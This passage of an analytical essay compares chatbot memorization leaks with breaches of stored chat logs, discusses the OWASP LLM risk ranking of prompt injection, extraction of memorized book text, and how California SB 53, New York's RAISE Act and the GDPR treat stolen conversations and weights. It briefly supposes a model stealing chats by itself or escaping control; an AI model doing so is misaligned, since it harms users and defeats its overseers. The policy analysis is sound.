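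A second reply is that paper counts don't measure money or staff. A chatbot company might have 40 engineers who maintain logins, access rules and servers, and two researchers who publish four papers a year on memorization. Someone who looked only at its papers would conclude that the company cares only about memorization, even though less than 5% of these employees work on it. This reply seems right within its limits, since a paper count can show what academics and company researchers publish but not what companies spend on security. Measuring that spending would require budgets or staffing figures, which companies rarely disclose in enough detail.

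The third reply is that some mistakes are irreversible. Bondu closed its open panel within ten minutes of the full report. Meta can't do the same for Llama 3.1 70B, because people around the world have downloaded the weights, along with whatever the model memorized. Any solution has to come before release, which is a good reason to study memorization before there are many victims.

The irreversibility argument is weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can add a filter or retire the model. The argument also doesn't make stolen chats less serious, since a company can't undo that kind of leak either. Closing the panel was enough for Bondu only because nobody else seems to have copied the transcripts. Notion can't get its users' chats back from whoever took them from Fireworks. Irreversibility therefore justifies particular attention to memorization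 in models that developers plan to release, especially those fine-tuned on private records.

Known leaks of memorized data may be few because research on memorization has helped prevent them. Developers remove duplicates from training data, train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and filter their answers, and researchers helped show that each of these measures was necessary.

A similar argument concerns prompt injection. OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance for programmers, ranks the main risks of applications that use language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared a vote by about 29 practitioners with 6,639 recorded incidents. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first among 20 risks, but it ranked 12th in the incident data, with a plausible range of fourth to 18th. Lambros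 and Wilson, who both help lead the OWASP project, suggest that successful attacks are rarer because companies defend against them.

They don't test that explanation, and there are others. Nearly 95% of their incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities. Such databases mainly record flaws in products, so they would usually miss a single case of someone tricking an assistant or a company leaving its database open. This makes the ranking a poor guide to infrastructure breaches. Overall, the practitioners' views matched the incident data so weakly that chance could explain the match. Both put disclosure of sensitive information near the top, one of the few points of agreement, but that category doesn't separate memorized text from other leaks.

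Extraction experiments partly test whether prevention explains the lack of known leaks of memorized data. If prevention were the whole explanation, researchers should find it hard to get memorized text out of chatbots, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a Harry Potter book from three of the four they tried in 2025. Prevention is still a reasonable explanation for some of the lack of leaks, probably alongside the low value of what an attacker would get and the difficulty of noticing a leak. Nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

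The same reply applies to infrastructure, because companies that use access rules and temporary credentials prevent breaches that nobody hears about. If prevention explains the low number of memorization leaks, then the high number of infrastructure breaches is also what remains after a great deal of ordinary security work.

### Stolen conversations in safety and data-protection law

The major AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and control the most serious dangers of their models. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have one. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, reproduces the bill's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

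The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. The one on computer security concerns practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", and none covers the security of user conversations. Developers can choose to address conversations too, but the 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks concentrated on preventing theft of the weights.

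That focus is reasonable because someone who steals the weights of a very capable model can run it without the company's safeguards. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks. It defines these as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A theft of chats by an ordinary thief with a stolen password would not meet this definition, but one that a model carried out by itself could if it did that much damage.

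The law's reporting rules are even narrower. A developer must report unauthorized access to a model's weights, including theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, which the Senate printed in January 2026, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

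Data-protection law already covers much of what these laws leave out. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data with security that suits the risk. A company must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them. The table compares the reporting duties for four hypothetical events, none involving immediate danger to life.

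| Event | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a million users' chats | No report | No report | Report, normally within 72 hours |
| A thief copies model weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | Depends on whether the weights count as personal data |
| A theft of model weights leads to a death | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Depends on whether the weights count as personal data |
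| A chatbot gives a stranger someone's memorized phone number | No report | No report | Unclear |

South Korea also requires companies to report breaches, and its regulator fined OpenAI for missing the deadline after the ChatGPT caching fault. These rules also cover small companies, which matters because small companies owned most of the open chat databases. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers that have trained extremely large models, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. Neither law would cover a wrapper app like Codeway's, regardless of how many chats it leaked.

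The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Every state has a law on notifying people about breaches, but these laws usually cover only listed kinds of data. California's list includes a username with its password, and a person's name together with a Social Security number, a bank account number with its access code, or medical information. If a thief stole Tom's log with his full name attached, the law would probably cover it because it mentions his epilepsy. A user who had written about being in debt or having an expired visa might get no notice, because neither is on the list.

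California requires companies to notify people only when an unauthorized person has acquired their data, or the company reasonably believes so. A company that finds its chat database publicly accessible, with no record of who accessed it, may decide it has nothing to report. Poor record-keeping can therefore make users less likely to hear about an exposure.

The legal argument over memorized data is about whether data-protection law applies at all. Mireshghallah and Li cite a 2025 European paper which argues that a model can itself be personal data if someone is reasonably likely to identify people by extracting information from it. Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, objects that regulators who imagine a model storing records like a database misunderstand both how it works and how privacy risks arise. If the European argument prevails, a developer might have to find and erase one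 person's details from weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Regulators can require a wrapper app to put an owner rule on its chat database without first settling whether a model is personal data.
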